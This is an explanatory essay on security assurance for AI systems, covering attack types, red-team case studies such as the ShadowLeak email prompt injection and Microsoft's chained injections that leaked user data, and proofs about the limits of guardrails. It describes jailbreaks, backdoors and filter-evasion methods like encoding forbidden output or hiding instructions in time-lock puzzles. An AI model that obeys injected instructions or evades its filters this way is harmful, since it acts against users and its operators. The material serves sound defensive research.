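# Continuous security testing and assurance of AI systems, and the research funding it requires

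## What is security assurance, and what can be attacked in an AI system?

Security assurance means gathering evidence that a system's protections are in place and keep working against deliberate attack. In artificial intelligence, it covers chatbots, image classifiers, coding assistants and agents, which are AI systems that take actions such as sending email or running code. These systems have the weaknesses of all software and some of their own. An attacker can contaminate the data a system learns from, hide instructions in a document it reads, or word a request to get around the developer's rules. New methods of attack keep appearing, so developers, outside specialists and government institutes test AI systems repeatedly, before and after release. Much of what they need to do this well still has to be researched, and that research needs funding.

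### Assurance and protection

Security engineers call a system's protections controls, such as a password check, a filter on outgoing messages, or a rule that lets a program read a folder but not delete it. Assurance means checking those controls. *Security Assurance in the Age of Generative AI* (Grzelak, Olive and Pande, 2025), a white paper on Google's practice, defines it as an effort across several teams to reach high confidence that the company's controls, procedures and architecture enforce its security policies. The paper compares it with quality assurance in a factory, where inspectors examine both the finished goods and the process that made them.

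If a company's AI assistant must never send out card numbers, a filter that blocks them is a control. Assurance is the work other people then do to find out whether the filter works. They try to get a card number past it, check that it is switched on in every version of the product, and watch the logs for numbers that got out anyway.

Four teams at Google share this work. Vulnerability management scans for known weaknesses. Detection and response looks for attacks that have got past the controls, and contains them. Threat intelligence studies who the attackers are and how they operate. The red team attacks the company's own systems, with permission, to find weaknesses before others do. When threat analysts describe a new technique, the red team builds an exercise around it, and vulnerability management turns the result into an automatic test. Repair, which Grzelak and colleagues call remediation,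 draws on all four teams. Their paper is Google's own account of how it organises this work and has no figures on how many weaknesses the teams catch or miss, so it is better evidence for what security assurance means than for how well the arrangement works.

### The conventional cycle

Security assurance for ordinary software follows a well-established routine that starts with a threat model, a statement of who the attacker is, what they can reach and what they want. For an online shop, the attacker might be a stranger with a web browser who wants the customer database.

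Programmers then review the code for places where the stranger could get in. One classic attack they look for is SQL injection, named after the language programs use to communicate with databases. The shop's search box passes whatever a visitor types to the database. If a visitor types a database command instead of a product name, the database may run it.

The next method is the penetration test, in which testers imitate real attackers against the running system. The standard description, *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues, 2008), comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that develops technical standards and guidelines. It divides the test into planning, discovery, attack and reporting. In planning, the testers and the system's owner agree on goals and rules before any testing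 begins. In discovery, the testers map the system and compare what they find with databases of known vulnerabilities. In the attack phase, they try to exploit those vulnerabilities, often several in combination, and each time they gain further access they return to discovery to examine what they can now see. The test also shows how skilled an attacker would have to be and whether the defenders notice. It takes a lot of expert labour and can crash a live system, which is one reason owners don't run such tests every day.

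The report lists the weaknesses and should also identify their root causes, which may lie in the organisation's procedures as much as in its code. Programmers then write a patch, and testers repeat the original attack to confirm that it fails. In the shop's case, the patch makes the database treat anything typed into the search box only as a search term. This fixes the weakness for every possible input, including those no tester tried. Scarfone and colleagues warn that assessments do not replace implementing and maintaining security controls.

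The cycle is under strain even for ordinary software. Google's *Combating AI-driven threats* (2026) calls manual patching unsustainable now that automated attackers can identify thousands of vulnerabilities in minutes. The cycle suits AI systems even less, largely because a trained model has no faulty line of code for a programmer to correct.

### Models, language models and agents

A trained model is a large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called weights. In the training stage, a program repeatedly feeds the model examples, measures how far its outputs are from the desired ones, and changes the weights slightly to reduce the error. In the deployment stage, the model processes new inputs. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), NIST's taxonomy of attacks on AI, distinguishes predictive models, such as a spam filter that sorts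 mail into two classes, from generative models, which produce text, images or other content.

A language model is a generative model that predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Developers first train it on a very large amount of text, much of it from the public internet. This gives it both wanted and unwanted abilities, so they train it further. For InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, people wrote ideal answers for the model to imitate. People also compared answers, and another round of training made the model more likely to produce the kind they preferred. Models refuse dangerous requests largely because of this kind of further training. Developers of applications built on the model usually put standing instructions, called the system prompt, before whatever the user types.

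An agent is a language model connected to software that lets it act. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of ways to attack agents, describes them as running in a loop. The software prompts the model for the next step, runs the tool the model picks (a web search, a shell command, an email program), adds the result to the model's input and repeats. The loop ends when the agent has reached its goal, used up its budget or refused. Text from a stranger's web page can therefore help determine what the agent does next.

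### Where the guardrails sit

A guardrail is any rule, filter, classifier or trained refusal meant to stop an AI system from doing what its operator forbids. *Implementing Secure AI Framework Controls in Google Cloud* (Curry and Chuvakin, 2025) groups Google's security controls into six domains: data, infrastructure, model, application, assurance and governance. Guardrails belong in the first four domains, separate from assurance.

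Developers can remove training data that is useful mainly for harm, and keep tamper-evident records of where each dataset came from. They can train the model to refuse harmful requests, or train it on attacks so that it learns to resist them (adversarial training). In the surrounding application, they can use the system prompt, classifiers that screen inputs and outputs, a short list of tools that the agent may use, and a rule that the user must approve an email before the agent sends it. In the infrastructure, they can control access to the weights, digitally sign model files to reveal tampering, limit how fast anyone can send queries, and run code written by the model in a sandbox, a closed-off environment where it can do little damage.

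Some of these are much easier to check than others. A filter with fixed rules always gives the same answer to the same input, and engineers can test it separately from the model. A classifier that screens a language model is usually a model itself. Vassilev and colleagues point out that attackers can fool it, possibly with the same input that fools the model behind it. Grzelak and colleagues treat output filters as a useful extra layer but rely on the limits a sandbox imposes for basic assurance.

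### The main attacks

The taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues, whose 2025 edition is still current in December 2026, classifies attacks by the kind of system, the stage at which the attack happens, the attacker's goal, and what the attacker controls and knows. An attacker may want to make a system unavailable, make it produce wrong results, or get at private information, all of which are familiar goals from older computer security. Generative models add a fourth goal, misuse, where the attacker wants the system's help with something its owner forbids. Knowledge matters because an attacker who has the weights (a white-box attack) can calculate what will work, while one who can only send inputs and read outputs (a black-box attack) has to find it by trial and error.

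Altered inputs are the most studied case. The attacker takes an input x that the model f classifies correctly and looks for a small change δ such that f(x + δ) is the wrong label. An attacker who has the model's weights can compute which pixel changes move the output most toward the desired result. An attacker without the weights can query the model instead, and recent techniques typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. Researchers have made a road-sign classifier mislabel signs by putting black and white stickers on them. Attackers in the field seem to use less mathematical methods. Researchers studying a commercial phishing-page detector examined 4,600 samples that its image classifier had marked as uncertain and found 100 deliberate evasions, made by cropping, masking or blurring pictures. A test that tries only the optimised attacks from the research literature could miss these.

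In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user, who tries to make the model do something its guardrails forbid. Some jailbreaks exploit conflicts between the model's training to follow instructions and its training to refuse. Others put the request in a form the model can interpret but its safety training didn't cover. In one experiment, researchers drew a forbidden word using keyboard characters, and the chatbot supplied information that it withheld when the same word was written in plain English.

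In prompt injection, a third party hides instructions in content that an AI system will read, so that the system acts against its own user. Grzelak and colleagues give the example of an agent managing someone's email that opens a message containing such instructions, then forwards sensitive information or deletes important data with that person's authority. The cause is similar to that of SQL injection in the shop's search box, because a language model takes in instructions and data through the same channel. Vassilev and colleagues call this "indirect" prompt injection, because they also use "prompt injection" for some attacks by users themselves.

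Poisoning happens earlier, in training. Microsoft released its chatbot Tay on Twitter in 2016. Tay kept learning from its conversations, and users corrupted it so badly that Microsoft took it down within a day. A less noticeable form of poisoning is the backdoor, where the attacker plants examples that teach the model to misbehave only when a certain word or pattern appears. Some large datasets are lists of web addresses, and an attacker may be able to buy a few of the listed domains and change what the pages contain. Real cases are rarer than demonstrations because the attacker needs some control over the training process. The documented cases that Vassilev and colleagues describe all involve systems that kept learning after release.

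In an extraction attack, the attacker queries a system to obtain information that was meant to stay private. Language models memorise parts of their training text, and researchers have recovered fragments of *New York Times* articles by giving a model one sentence and letting it continue. For certain pairs of model and dataset, a small set of fixed queries extracted more than 60% of the hidden prompts. An attacker may want only to learn whether a given person's record was in the training data, which is sensitive if the data came from patients with a rare disease. Queries can also reveal details of the model itself. Researchers used them to work out unpublished internal dimensions of commercial language models, along with one layer of the weights. An attacker can then use such details in stronger, white-box attacks.

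The last target is the tools and suppliers that an AI system depends on. Some model file formats can carry code that runs as soon as someone loads the file, so a model downloaded from an untrusted source may attack the computer. Dehghantanha gives the example of a calculator plug-in that works normally until a certain phrase appears in the prompt, then acts with the agent's privileges. Ordinary programming mistakes can also expose a system. One study cited in the survey found 19 flaws across 11 software frameworks that let an attacker run code remotely.

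These attacks can be combined. When a coding assistant reads a poisoned project description and runs the command in it, the attack starts as a prompt injection, but the damage comes from the shell tool and the lack of any check between the injection and the tool. Grzelak and colleagues therefore want the whole product tested in a realistic simulation, in addition to tests of each part.

### What "continuous" means

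Continuous testing can include pauses between tests. The usage comes from US government practice, where an official has to authorise a computer system before an agency may run it. *Supplemental Guidance on Ongoing Authorization* (Dempsey, Ross and Stine, 2014) is NIST's guidance on keeping that authorisation up to date, which NIST has since merged into its main publication on risk management. According to Federal News Network's *NIST tells agencies how to get ready for continuous monitoring*, reviews can be time-driven, at intervals the organisation sets according to the risk, or event-driven, after events such as significant changes to the system or its environment, or new information about threats and vulnerabilities.

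For an AI system, this gives three triggers for a new test. The simplest is time, as when a company reruns its tests every month whether or not anything seems to have happened. The second is a change in the system, which might be a new version of the model, another round of training, a rewritten system prompt or a newly connected tool. An email assistant that gains access to a payment service needs a fresh test even if its weights are unchanged, because a successful prompt injection can now move money. The third is a change in the threat, such as the publication of a new kind of jailbreak, which can happen without any change in the system. Vassilev and colleagues similarly argue for evaluating models after deployment as well as before it, because an evaluation measures vulnerability at one moment and new attacks, data or capabilities can change the result. By this standard, a yearly penetration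 test with nothing in between is periodic testing, and an attack published the week after it could go untried for most of a year.

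## How does testing a machine-learning system differ from testing ordinary software?

The conventional cycle of review, attack, patch and retest depends on three conditions that testers usually take for granted. Someone can say what the program should do, the program does the same thing every time, and a programmer can find and correct the faulty line when something goes wrong. A language model doesn't fully meet any of these conditions, which changes the work at almost every stage.

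### What changes for the tester

With a model, it's often unclear what counts as a failure. NVISO's *Why the pentesting playbook doesn’t fit*, an article by a penetration testing manager at a security firm, contrasts a discount function with a model that summarises meeting notes. If the function should turn 100 into 10, any other result is a bug. The model may produce three bullet points or two paragraphs, and both can be right. Nobody can list every acceptable answer, so the tester instead writes down what the model must never do, such as reveal its system prompt or send a customer's address to a stranger. The tester doesn't check for failures that nobody thought to forbid.

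A clear rule can still be hard to test. NVISO describes an unnamed team that launched a chatbot with one rule, to keep its system prompt secret, after testing it against known jailbreak patterns. Two days later a user extracted the prompt with a variation that the automated tests had never tried. The chatbot had produced text without crashing, so someone had to judge that text to see that anything was wrong. According to *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025), another language model can score simple cases, such as whether a reply contains hate speech, but Microsoft's AI red team relies on specialists for fields like medicine. Vendors also disagree about which model weaknesses to count. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025), a study of AI vendors' policies on vulnerability reports, found that the policies consistently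 cover some weaknesses but fairly often exclude others.

Outputs also vary between runs. A language model usually picks each token at random from a weighted list of likely ones, so an attack can fail once and work a minute later. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes a malicious email, reported by outside researchers in 2025, that worked 50% of the time in testing, so a single try had an even chance of missing the problem. Testers therefore repeat each attack and report a success rate, which takes far longer than running it once. When Microsoft's team checked an image generator for gender bias, they sent every prompt 50 times and labelled the pictures by hand. Testers can reduce the randomness by fixing the seed (the number that starts the random choices), which makes runs easier to compare, but NVISO warns that a model can still break its rules with the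 seed fixed.

When an attack works, the tester can't point to a faulty line of code, and reading the model's weights explains very little. Bullwinkel and colleagues write that ordinary security flaws are usually reproducible, explainable and easy to rate for severity. But when a prompt draws out a harmful answer, testers often don't know how likely it is to work again, why it worked, or which other prompts would do the same. Their report then lists examples without identifying a cause, so the developer has to guess how far the problem extends.

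Fixing one flaw in a model can make something else worse, because the same weights produce all of its behaviour. Training it to refuse one kind of request, for example, may change how it answers others. Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that mitigations can introduce new risks, and recommend repeated rounds of attack and repair. After each repair, testers therefore have to check that the model still resists attacks that failed before and still answers legitimate requests.

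Code around a model raises a similar difficulty. In *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities*, Ma, Rong and colleagues (2026) had AI coding agents repair flaws in software that uses language models. On average, 72.3% of the patches passed either the security tests or the tests of normal function, but not both. That rate is probably out of date, because newer models have overtaken those the agents used, such as GPT-5.2-Codex. The conflict between blocking attacks and keeping the product useful is likely to last longer. In one project that used a model to check claims, a developer knowingly left a faulty threshold in place because correcting it without new measurements would "trade tonight's false blocks for a new, unmeasured set of them".

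Behaviour can also change when the customer has changed nothing. Many companies send requests to a supplier's model instead of running their own, and the supplier may update it. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that larger models can often read encoded text that smaller ones can't. An attack hidden in such an encoding fails against the smaller model only because the model can't decode it, so the attack may start to work if the supplier switches to a more capable model. Testers therefore need to record the model version with each result, because the result applies only to that version.

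The software that connects models to tools changes quickly too. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* reports on a survey in which seven agent projects released updates at least daily, one of them every eight hours on average. Even an unchanged model can become less accurate as the world moves away from its training data. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Cyber security risks to artificial intelligence* (2024), research commissioned by the UK government, lists this "concept drift" as a vulnerability because attackers may exploit the declining accuracy or shift the model's inputs to their advantage.

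The remaining difference is that an AI agent receives instructions and data through the same channel, which makes it hard to say where an attack could enter. Testers of a web shop can list the fields where strangers can submit text. For an agent, that list includes every email, web page, attachment and image it may read, and any of them may contain something the model treats as a command.

### Two injection flaws, from report to retest

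In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published in December 2025, David C calls the comparison between the two dangerous because they look so alike that many web-security specialists expect the same fix to work. Following one flaw of each kind from report to retest shows how they differ.

For the online shop whose search box runs database commands, the tester's report includes the exact text to type, and a programmer who types it sees the same result every time. The programmer traces the problem to a line that pastes the visitor's text into a database query. The standard repair is a parameterised query, where the program sends the database a command with a gap and supplies the visitor's text separately to fill it. At the retest, the database searches for the attack text as if it were a product name and finds nothing.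 The tester can also read the new line and search the rest of the code for queries built the old way. If there are none, the flaw is fixed for every input.

In June 2025, researchers at the security firm Radware told OpenAI that a single email with hidden instructions could make a ChatGPT agent leak data from a user's Gmail inbox. OpenAI patched this in early August, according to ThaiCERT's *“ShadowLeak” Vulnerability Exposes Gmail Data via ChatGPT Deep Research* (2025). The patch restricted what ChatGPT could do with web addresses. Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data* reports that a Radware researcher then found a variant that bypassed the restriction completely. OpenAI received a report of the variant in September and fixed it in mid-December.

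Going by David C's argument, the problem probably lies in how language models work rather than in a careless patch. A database engine has separate operations for running a command and for handling a value, so a programmer can control which one is applied to a piece of text. A language model has only one operation, which is to predict the next token from all the text so far, including both the user's request and the stranger's email. Developers can train the model to give priority to the user, mark the email as untrusted, or try to detect attacks before the model reads them. These measures lower the success rate of attacks, but each is an attempt to impose a distinction that the model itself doesn't have. Blocking known phrases is especially weak, since an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. When the tester resends the original email and the attack fails, the tester has learned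 something about that email, but there is no corrected line of code to inspect that would show whether all other malicious emails would fail too.

A tester can still verify the controls that limit what happens after a model has been fooled. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) describes one. ChatGPT opens a web address automatically only if a separate crawler, with no access to anyone's conversations, has already found that exact address on the public web. Such an address is unlikely to contain a user's secrets. The check is ordinary code, so a tester can examine it like other software. OpenAI guarantees only that the check prevents quiet leaks through the address itself, not that the page is trustworthy or free of harmful instructions. A later setting, Lockdown Mode, blocks more of the routes by which data could leave, but injected text can still reach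 the model and affect its answers, according to OpenAI's help page (quoted in Willison, 2026).

David C therefore recommends treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a privileged program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into acting for them. Since nobody can guarantee that the model won't be tricked, designers should limit what it can do. One rule he cites is that a model should have no more privileges than the party whose text it is reading. Under this rule, an email agent can't use privileged tools while it handles a stranger's message. Testers can then work out how much damage the agent could do if it obeyed an attacker completely. If that damage is still unacceptable, David C says, the job may not suit a language model.

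His claim is about current models, and he says only that prompt injection "may never" be fully mitigated. He bases this on how the models work, separately from the mathematical proofs about the limits of guardrails. OpenAI has a similar view of its own products. Fortune (2025) quotes the company as writing that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", though according to The Decoder it is optimistic that finding attacks early and responding fast can greatly reduce the real-world risk. The tester therefore keeps the email agent's flaw on the list of open risks and notes what now contains it.

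### The ordinary software around the model

Testers of AI systems still need the skills used to test ordinary software. Much of an email agent, for example, is ordinary software, including a login page, a database and libraries for opening attachments, and attackers can attack any of it.

AI systems can have the same security flaws as ordinary software. By October 2024, Microsoft's red team had carried out more than 80 operations covering over 100 generative AI products. In one, the team tested an AI video-processing service that used an outdated copy of FFmpeg, a common video program. The testers exploited it with a file that made the server send requests to internal systems on their behalf. The developers fixed the flaw by updating FFmpeg and running it in an isolated environment without network access. In their account of the team's work, Bullwinkel and colleagues also cite outside research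 in which eavesdroppers reconstructed encrypted chatbot replies from the lengths of the tokens. That weakness was in how the service transmitted data, so changing the model would not have fixed it.

"Lessons from Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products" presents eight lessons. The first is to begin with what a system can do and where people will use it, because the same model poses more risk when summarising patient records than when helping with fiction. Another is that simple attacks on the whole system often work as well as mathematically optimised attacks on the model, and sometimes better. The paper recommends using automation to test more widely while leaving judgement to people. It distinguishes red teaming from running a standard benchmark, which can measure only kinds of harm that somebody has already defined. It also concludes that language models amplify existing security risks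 and add new ones, and that red teams should test for both.

Their last lesson is that securing AI systems will never be finished. The practical aim is to make attacks cost more than they are worth. They expect today's prompt injections to be largely contained in time, as layered defences have largely contained the buffer overflows of the early 2000s, a class of memory error. David C's article gives a reason to doubt the comparison. He groups buffer overflows with SQL injection because a computer can enforce a boundary between data and instructions in memory. If he is right, prompt injection may prove harder to contain.

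In a literature review for the UK government, researchers from Grant Thornton and Manchester Metropolitan University tried to sort vulnerabilities by origin. They labelled a vulnerability "AI" if it arises only because AI is present and "software" if it would exist anyway. Of the 32 entries, 11 are labelled AI, 6 software and 15 both. Inadequate input validation appears twice, as a software vulnerability where the attacker manipulates a database query and as an AI vulnerability where the attacker injects instructions into a model. Some of the labels are doubtful. Insider threats and poor threat modelling are labelled only as AI, although companies had both long before machine learning. The list also doesn't show how often each kind of flaw occurs.

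### How common is each kind?

More recently, Ma and colleagues collected 2,888 recorded vulnerabilities in 230 open-source components used with language models. Five researchers then checked each one and found 41 (1.4%) that an attacker could exploit only if the model acted. In an earlier collection of 1,229 vulnerabilities, Ma and colleagues counted 11 of this kind. Most of the rest were familiar kinds of flaws, such as those that let a visitor read files outside the permitted folder.

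Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild*, found a larger share of prompt injection problems. They examined 295 security advisories on GitHub, the main site for sharing code, and saw no new class of coding error. They labelled 100 of the advisories by how the weakness becomes exposed, allowing more than one label each. Supply-chain problems appeared in 44, excessive permissions for the model in 20 and prompt injection in 18. The share for prompt injection is probably higher because they sampled only packages built for language models or often used with them.

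The newest count comes from *Fast Decisions, Hidden Risks* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which studied 523 programs, only weeks old, built on decision models. These models return a choice or a score with a probability instead of free text. Of the 1,359 vulnerabilities found, only 35 arose mainly because the program relied on instructions or evidence it shouldn't have. The most common type, with 202 cases, was sending out sensitive data by mistake. In one home-automation program, a user asked to lock the front door and the model chose the option whose description covered locking, but the program's own code translated that option into the command to unlock.

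Downloaded models also carry the risks of ordinary software. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026) traced 16,977 vulnerable models to more than 5,000 code repositories. Developers often loaded these models without checking where the files came from or whether anyone had altered them.

These counts probably understate the model's role in security flaws. Vulnerability databases list affected packages and version numbers, and a jailbreak of a hosted chatbot has neither. Li and colleagues kept only weaknesses that they could tie to code in a repository or a release. Prompt injection is also a general property of systems that read untrusted text, so the databases may not have a separate entry for every affected product. Flaws in which the model was necessary were also rated critical, the highest severity, more often than flaws in any of Ma and colleagues' comparison groups (51.2% of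 41 flaws).

Prompt injection is more prominent in other evidence. Help Net Security reports on a survey in which it is common to most of the agent incidents. Valid reports of prompt injection rose by 540% in 2025, according to figures NVISO cites from HackerOne, a company that runs programmes rewarding people who report flaws. That rise may partly reflect more people looking. The incident evidence is compatible with the database counts, because an attack can begin with prompt injection and do its damage through an ordinary flaw. In the sample that Shifat and colleagues labelled, 10 of the 18 prompt-injection cases also involved a model with excessive permissions.

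Security research on AI agents has focused more on the model than on the agent's actions. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (Hossain, Hossain and Ansari, 2026) reviews 85 papers on agent security from 2023 to 2025. Two-thirds dealt with manipulated inputs such as prompt injection and jailbreaks, while 4.7% dealt with agents' actions, including misuse of tools and escape from a sandbox. The review describes this balance as out of line with real-world risk.

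Ordinary flaws aren't always closed in practice either. Developers began work on 1,089 of the vulnerabilities in the programs that Li and colleagues studied. In 198 of those cases the reported attack still worked afterwards, and in another 136 it would work if someone configured the program badly. A programmer can permanently close a database injection flaw, but somebody still has to write a correct patch, apply it everywhere and check that it works.

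One of Microsoft's testing operations required skill in both testing models and conventional penetration testing. The testers first used a prompt injection, written in a language with little training data, to learn the names of a product's internal functions. They then used a second injection to make the model write a script that called those functions. The system ran the script, which sent out private user data. Testing the model alone would not have shown that the script could reach this data, and a conventional penetration test might never have produced the script.

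## Can any fixed set of guardrails be made unbreakable?

In June 2026 NIST announced a mathematical proof that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt, and presented it as a reason to replace "one and done" security with continuous monitoring and updating. Apostol Vassilev, first author of NIST's taxonomy of attacks, had published the proof in May in *IEEE Security & Privacy* as Vassilev (2026), *Robust AI Security and Alignment*. Its core mathematics is sound but doesn't establish what NIST announced. Other researchers have proved limits closer to that claim under narrower assumptions, and some designers have obtained firm guarantees by limiting what they promise.

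### The proof

The preprint of the article, Vassilev (2025), contains the full proof. An organisation has a policy, Π, that defines which prompts are unacceptable, and guardrails that enforce it. Vassilev calls the guardrails a checker, C. The checker receives a statement T, such as "this prompt violates the policy", and a proposed proof p. C(T, p) = 1 exactly when T is true and p is a proof of T that the checker can verify.

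The main theorem is that for any checker C, there is a true statement T that C can't confirm, meaning that C(T, p) ≠ 1 for every p. Vassilev concludes from this that for any policy, some adversarial prompts will evade it.

The argument comes from the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, who in 1974 published a version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem that uses the lengths of computer programs. A program that prints the letter "a" a million times can be very short. A million letters typed at random have no pattern to exploit, so the shortest program that prints them is about as long as the letters themselves. Chaitin showed that any system for checking proofs has a limit, and that the system can't prove of any particular string that it needs a program longer than that limit. Vassilev applies this to forbidden prompts:

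1. There are infinitely many forbidden prompts. Anyone can make a forbidden prompt longer by adding a harmless sentence at the front, so no forbidden prompt is the longest.
2. Choose a large number n. Only finitely many programs are n bits long or shorter, and each prints at most one prompt. Infinitely many forbidden prompts therefore need a longer program. If x is one of them, then the statement T, "every algorithm that outputs x is of length > n", is true.
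3. Now write a program that goes through the forbidden prompts and all possible proofs, shortest first. When the checker accepts a proof of T for some prompt x, the program prints x and stops.
4. This search program is short. The only part that depends on n is the number n itself, which takes about log₂ n bits to write down (30 bits for a billion). If n is large enough, the whole program is shorter than n bits.
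5. Suppose the search succeeds. Then a program shorter than n bits has printed x, just after the checker confirmed that no such program exists. A checker that accepts only truths can't do this, so the search never ends. T is true of infinitely many forbidden prompts, and the checker can't confirm it for any of them.

Real models accept a limited amount of text at a time, called the context window. The number of possible prompts is therefore finite, though far too large to test them all. Vassilev's version of the theorem for this situation has two cases. If the programs of up to n bits can't print every forbidden prompt, the search argument works as before. If they can, T is false for every forbidden prompt, the checker never accepts it, and Vassilev counts the theorem as satisfied. But satisfying the theorem requires a true statement that the checker can't confirm, and T is false in this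 case.

The finite version also has a problem of scale. The search program has to contain the checker, so n must be larger than the checker. But a program can output any prompt by quoting it, so the shortest program for a prompt is never much longer than the prompt itself. At Vassilev's average of four characters per token, a window of a million tokens holds about 32 million bits of text. A classifier with a billion weights, stored at eight bits each, takes up 8 billion bits. For a guardrail of that size, probably no n is both large enough for step 4 and small enough for step 2.

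### The missing premise

The version for unlimited prompts doesn't have this problem, but its last step, from an unprovable statement T to a successful jailbreak, is difficult to justify. T is about the length of the programs that print x, not whether x is forbidden. Vassilev takes x from the set of prompts that the policy "deems unacceptable and blocks", so the guardrails already block x and don't need to prove T to do so.

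Suppose a chatbot's only guardrail blocks every prompt. All five steps of the proof still work, and there is still a true T that the checker can't confirm, but no attack gets through. A bank could build a slightly more useful chatbot that accepts five fixed questions, such as "What is my balance?", and rejects everything else. The theorem applies to this chatbot too, but no prompt can jailbreak it.

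The requirement that the system stay useful rules out unbreakable guardrails. Call the harmful prompts H and the prompts that the guardrails admit A. The guardrails are unbreakable if A contains nothing from H, which is easy to arrange if A can be tiny. Suppose, though, that the operator also wants the system to answer a large set of harmless prompts, O. If no program can decide membership in any set that contains all of O and nothing from H, then any automatic guardrail that admits all of O must also admit some attack. This is NIST's conclusion, but reaching it requires premises about how hard harmful prompts are to recognise and how much the system has to answer, and Vassilev's proof uses neither.

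His article does make an informal case for something similar, based on the ambiguity of language. In one of his examples, a historian, a student of cryptography or a thief could ask how people break the encryption that banks use. Refusing the request fails the historian and the student, but allowing it may help the thief. This is a good reason to expect that useful chatbots will stay breakable, but it doesn't depend on the work of Gödel or Chaitin.

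Vassilev's proof seems to have drawn no published criticism as of early December 2026. Help Net Security's *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt* reports the conclusion without questioning it.

NIST's practical advice doesn't depend on the theorem. Vassilev recommends that red teams constantly search for new adversarial prompts, developers update guardrails against whatever the teams find, and operators prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. The theorem alone can't justify the updates, because guardrails that change every day are still a finite set on any given day. Vassilev argues for updating because the proof doesn't show how to find a successful attack, so each new rule may make attackers' search harder and eventually too expensive. That has to be tested by experiment, and experiments in which researchers broke published defences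 are better evidence for continuous testing than the proof is.

### Limits that concern forbidden content

Some other impossibility results do require the guardrails to be useful. In *The Defense Trilemma*, Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026) consider a filter that rewrites prompts before they reach the model. They score each prompt by how far the model's behaviour departs from what its developers want, and call a prompt safe if its score is below a threshold. They prove that a filter can't have all three of these properties: similar prompts get similar rewrites, safe prompts pass through unchanged, and every prompt that comes out is safe. The proof assumes that the space of prompts is connected, with no gaps between safe and unsafe regions.

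The reason is that a series of safe prompts can get closer and closer to the threshold, τ. The filter leaves each safe prompt unchanged and treats similar prompts similarly, so it must also leave the prompt that the series approaches unchanged. That prompt scores exactly τ, so it is not safe. Bhatt and colleagues point out that a filter could avoid this problem by replacing every prompt with the same safe one, but then every user would get the same response.

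The basic result shows only that a prompt exactly at the threshold survives the filter, and such a prompt may do very little harm. Proving that clearly unsafe prompts also survive requires the further condition that, near the boundary, the score rises faster than the filter can bring it down. The theorem also leaves out many common defences, including safety training, output filters and human review. It applies only to filters that treat similar prompts similarly, which excludes a classifier that simply rejects some prompts, since it accepts one prompt and refuses a very similar one.

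Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) argue in *LLM Censorship* that a filter that judges the meaning of a model's output must permit everything or nothing to be consistent. They assume that the model can apply any reversible code the user describes, that the filter has no access to that code, and that a coded version of a forbidden text is as forbidden as the original. For example, a user could get past a filter that blocks card numbers by having the assistant write each digit as the name of a colour. For any forbidden text and any permitted one, some code turns the first into the second, so the filter must treat every text as possibly forbidden.

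This result holds for outputs of limited length, so it is more realistic than a theorem about unlimited computers. But its standard is severe, because it rules out even a weather report if someone might have a code that turns it into prohibited content. Glukhov and colleagues also show that judging programs by their behaviour is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm gives the right answer in every case, though they concede that this doesn't strictly apply to real computers, which have limited memory. Their other objection, which applies to every kind of filter, is that a user can ask for harmless pieces in separate conversations and combine them afterwards. An operator can avoid much of this by allowing only approved inputs and outputs, but that makes the system much less useful. Glukhov and colleagues suggest treating this as a computer security problem and using measures such as access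 controls and user monitoring.

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, study filters that have less computing power than the model they guard, as is usual because running a second model of the same size on every prompt is expensive. Their main theorem relies on time-lock puzzles, a cryptographic method that lets anyone lock a message quickly but requires a fixed amount of computation to open it. An attacker locks a harmful instruction in a puzzle, then hides the puzzle in the word choices of an ordinary-looking prompt. The filter can't distinguish this prompt from an innocent one because, unlike the model, it doesn't have time to open the puzzle.

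The theorem considers only filters that accept innocent prompts with high probability, to exclude a filter that rejects everything. It also assumes that secure time-lock puzzles exist, that there are many different innocent prompts, and that the filter can't see inside the model. Under these assumptions, it proves that some model exists for which no such filter works. Ball and colleagues construct that model and admit that its behaviour may be contrived. They argue that flaws in cryptography have often looked artificial until somebody exploited them, as in the 2016 theft of more than $60 million through a weakness in Ethereum smart contracts. The result is a good reason to be wary of relying on a small filter alone, but it doesn't show that today's chatbots have the flaw.

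Their theorem on output filters applies even to filters that run for longer than the model. They construct a model and a standard of harm, chosen so that no efficient filter can tell harmful answers from harmless ones. They note that an output filter is trivial to build when harm is easy to recognise.

The newest of these results, *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, November 2026), is about a gatekeeper that reads each program an AI agent writes and decides whether it may run. The rules require that a program never perform a forbidden action, never let its output depend on a secret, and always answer eventually. The theorem assumes that the programs can express any computation and have no time limit, that the rules apply to visible behaviour, and that every verdict comes with evidence a machine can check in finite time.

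Under these assumptions, no gatekeeper can approve all the safe programs and none of the unsafe ones. For example, a program could search for an even number greater than two that is not the sum of two primes, and perform the forbidden action if it finds one. This program is safe exactly when Goldbach's conjecture is true. If it runs for a million steps without performing the action, it could still do so later. Watching a program for long enough will reveal any violation of the first rule, but for the other two rules, neither violations nor compliance can always be confirmed.

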